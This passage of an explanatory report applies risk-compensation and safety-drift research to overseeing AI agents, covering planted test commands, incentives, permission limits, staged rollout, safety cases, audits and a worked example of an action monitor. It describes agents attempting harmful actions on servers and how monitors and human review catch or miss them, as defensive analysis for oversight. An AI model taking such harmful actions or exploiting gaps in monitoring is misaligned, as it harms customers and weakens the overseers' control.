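Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may go months without seeing a dangerous one. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among the real ones, much as airport software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Staff would learn what a dangerous request looks like, and the company would learn how many they catch. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only 13.6% of planted commands, which suggests that reviewers could improve. The exercise can't prepare people for dangers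 nobody thought to plant, and the company would have to update it for each new model.

### Pressure that has to continue

Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work only while they last. A campaign gives people a reason to resist a shortcut, but they need that reason every day because the shortcut is still as quick and cheap as before.

A campaign might deter the ferry company's managers as much as an extra cost of £500 per unit of intensity would. Since each unit earns £1,000, the campaign would halve the net gain from running the ships harder, and accidents would fall from 50 to 25 per 100,000 sailings. They would return to 50 when the campaign ended. If a busy season doubled the earnings from each unit, accidents would rise to 75 even with the campaign still running, more than before it began. Keeping them at 25 would require a deterrent three times as strong.

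Aviation and spaceflight provide the best evidence of both the value and the weakness of this pressure. Regulators made Alaska Airlines restore its jackscrew maintenance within weeks of the crash, while NASA lost many of the improvements it had made after *Challenger*. Rasmussen credited campaigns and similar methods with much of industry's safety record, but thought further progress would probably require changing what shapes people's behaviour in a particular workplace.

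Liability can last longer than a campaign because it does not depend on enthusiasm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company put growth and speed ahead of safety. Developers have more reason to avoid accidents if they expect such lawsuits to succeed. But courts usually act after the harm, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

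### Paying people not to have accidents

Wilde wanted to reward people for periods without accidents. A reward for obeying one rule leaves room for compensation, because a driver who earns a bonus for keeping to the speed limit can still follow too closely. Swapping one risk for another in this way would not help the driver earn a bonus for avoiding accidents.

In his 1994 chapter on economic incentives, Wilde argued that if booms and recessions can change the accident rate, employers and governments can change it deliberately. He briefly reviewed earlier studies and tentatively identified what the most effective incentive programmes required, at work and on the road.

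*The long-term effects of a token economy on safety performance in open-pit mining* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) describes one of the longest trials of safety incentives, at two American mines. Workers received trading stamps, exchangeable for goods, if they and their work group avoided injuries that led to lost working time. Days lost to injury fell greatly, the improvement lasted for years, and the mines saved far more than the stamps cost. Researchers did not randomly assign miners to the scheme, so other changes may have contributed.

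Such schemes also give people a reason to hide injuries, particularly if a report would cost their colleagues a bonus. If a mine records 40 injuries in the year before a scheme and 24 in the year after, injuries appear to have fallen by 40%. But if workers now hide a quarter of their injuries, the true number is 32, a fall of only 20%. The two mines tried to discourage this by taking stamps away from workers who failed to report an injury. Researchers can also check whether serious injuries, which are harder to hide, fall along with minor ones.

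Bonuses work less well when accidents are very rare. An AI team with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year would collect its bonus in 99 years out of 100, and a team with twice the risk would collect it in 98. If taking the extra risk earned the team £10,000 a year, the bonus would have to be £1 million to match it. An AI company could instead reward staff for something more common, such as reporting a near miss, though some might report trivial ones to earn the money.

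### Limits that people cannot trade for speed

A speed limiter prevents a vehicle's engine from driving it faster than a set speed. In the European Union, for example, limiters hold heavy lorries to 90 km/h. The better brakes in the report's first example shortened the stopping distance from that speed by ten metres, and a limiter would keep the driver from using up those metres by driving faster.

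However, a driver at 90 km/h could still use up the whole ten-metre gain by following the car ahead 0.4 seconds more closely or reacting 0.4 seconds later. Jackson and Blackman's simulator study, in which lower speed limits did not reduce accidents, fits this objection, though it was small. Even if drivers compensate so fully that the number of crashes stays the same, a limiter still has an advantage, because slower crashes usually do less harm.

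People do not compensate for protection they do not notice, because noticing it is one of Hedlund's conditions for compensation. Steel beams in car doors are the best example so far, since changes in behavior offset almost none of their safety benefit.

An AI company can tell an agent never to delete customer records, or it can give the agent an account that cannot delete them. The restricted account still works if the agent misreads its instructions or a hurried employee approves the wrong request. The company could also run a monitor that the agent's users don't know about, so that they have no reason to relax. But this would keep people uninformed about a system they are responsible for. The managers who paid for the monitor would still know about it and could use it to justify giving the agent harder work.

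Limits can also be relaxed. Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals were limits, but the airline extended them, and the regulator approved or accepted the changes. A company that sets a limit therefore needs to decide who may relax it and what evidence they must have.

### Making a crossed boundary less harmful

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks from AI. A resilient organisation expects some safeguards to fail and prepares to limit the damage. Seat belts are the best evidence that people may leave protection that limits damage in place.

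Organisations may respond differently. The ferry company accepted more accidents when they became cheaper. An AI company that can undo any change its agent makes might test the agent less, even though it cannot undo a leak of private data.

Staff also need to be able to work without the AI, because otherwise the company has a strong reason to keep a faulty system running. Occasional days without it may not preserve their skills, since the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study had such days and did worse on them. A hospital could have a second doctor review some recordings and tell the first doctor what they missed, or keep a few doctors who regularly work without AI.

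Staged access limits how many people a faulty system can harm before anyone notices the fault. Suppose a company's new agent fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks. If a few customers first give the agent 20,000 tasks, the company can expect two serious failures and has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. If the company starts with a million tasks, it can expect 100. But a fault that appears once in 10 million tasks would probably not show up in the first stage, and the company might take the good result as a reason to expand faster.

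### Has the work moved away from what was approved?

A company can use any of these approaches and still drift, so it needs a way to notice. It can start with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated use. For example, a company might argue that an agent is safe enough because it works mostly on test servers, people check 40% of its tasks, and a monitor blocks half of its harmful actions. If any of these stops being true, the argument no longer holds, even if there has been no accident.

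Rasmussen made the same point about hazardous plants. Once regulators have accepted a plant because its predicted risk is low, the assumptions behind the prediction need to be monitored. He thought updating the risk analysis during operation would be much simpler than making the first prediction, because the company could record how its staff worked instead of guessing.

What a company should monitor also depends on how often accidents happen. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of hazard:

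- Minor injuries at work are common enough for a company to count them and see whether safety is improving.
- Air crashes and hotel fires are rarer. Investigators learn from each one, and companies monitor the defences against the next.
- Nuclear meltdowns are so rare and so harmful that engineers cannot wait to learn from them. They have to check that every barrier works as the design assumed.

An AI agent may present all three kinds of hazard. It could send a customer the wrong refund, break into another company's computers, or contribute to a catastrophe. A drop in wrong refunds is little evidence that the other two have become less likely.

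Near-miss reports can help with the middle group, if people are willing to make them. US pilots can report their mistakes to NASA's confidential scheme, and the regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI company could similarly protect an employee who reports having approved a dangerous command. Reports may rise at first because staff trust the scheme, so the company should also track how serious the reported events are.

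A company can also choose a poor measure. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The number of approvals is a similarly poor measure of human review, because people can approve a request without reading it.

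### Which audits and pledges are binding?

Outsiders can check whether a company's practice has changed, but few have a legal right to do so. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Yes, for the largest AI developers | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | No | Signed in September, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
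| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No law requires them | One team has had employee-like access since October |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No law requires them | Agreements with four organisations, signed in November |

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the audits apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay an outside auditor to check that they comply. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2027, the law prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois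 Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

Such an audit is well suited to finding migration, because it compares what a company does with its written framework. It is less useful if the framework was weak to begin with. A company may also relax its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Outsiders could then see the standard slipping, which was difficult at NASA before *Challenger*.

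The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026) reports an objection from TechNet, an industry group, that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

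President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) points out that the accord is not a law and sets no common auditor or test method.

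The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord doesn't let anyone fine a company for missing these deadlines, but a missed deadline is easier to notice when it is public.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have office space, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

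OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says that none of them can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The blogger thezvi objects that none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most serious gap for detecting migration.

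Outside access can be useful even when it is limited. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two organisations found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Audits can decay like other safeguards. Kroll and colleagues warn that people may come to treat risk management as an end in itself, without asking whether it reduces risk. The AI companies also choose their own evaluators under the current pledges, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

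### A monitor, before and after

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to maintain its live servers and its test servers, which can break without affecting customers. The company adds a monitor that checks each action and blocks half of the harmful ones, so its engineers expect 50% fewer to get through. It might record the following in the month before adding the monitor and in a month half a year later.

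| What to record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Permissions: share of tasks on live servers | 10% | 30% |
| Human review: share of tasks that people check | 40% | 20% |
| Harmful actions that the agent attempts | 20 | 30 |
| Harmful actions that the monitor blocks | – | 15 |
| Harmful actions that reviewers catch | 8 | 3 |
| Incidents: harmful actions that get through | 12 | 12 |
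| Average number of these on live servers | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The example assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action in the tasks they check, and that harmful actions are equally common on both kinds of server.

The monitor alone would have halved the incidents from 12 to six. The extra tasks raised the number to nine, and the reduction in human review raised it to 12, which offset the whole benefit in total incidents. Incidents per task have fallen by a third instead of a half, an offset of 33%. But incidents on live servers, where they can hurt customers, have tripled because the agent now has wider permissions.

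The company needs all the rows to see that the monitor works but that other changes have used up the margin it added. Someone who saw only the 15 blocked actions might conclude that the agent had become safer, while someone who saw only total incidents might conclude that the monitor did not work. The company should also write down its plans before it installs the monitor.

In practice, the company would not know about every harmful action. If it thoroughly checked a random 1,000 of the first month's 10,000 tasks, it would find only about one of the 12 harmful actions that got through. Even if it found them all, a fall from 12 to six in a single month could easily be chance. It would need several months of records from both before and after the change. It could also plant imitation harmful actions to measure how many the monitor and the reviewers catch.

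The first three rows are much easier to measure, because the company can count tasks, permissions and reviews from its own logs. It could therefore set limits on them in advance. For example, if more than 15% of tasks involve live servers, or people check fewer than 35%, the company might give the agent no further permissions until someone outside the team has reviewed the safety case.
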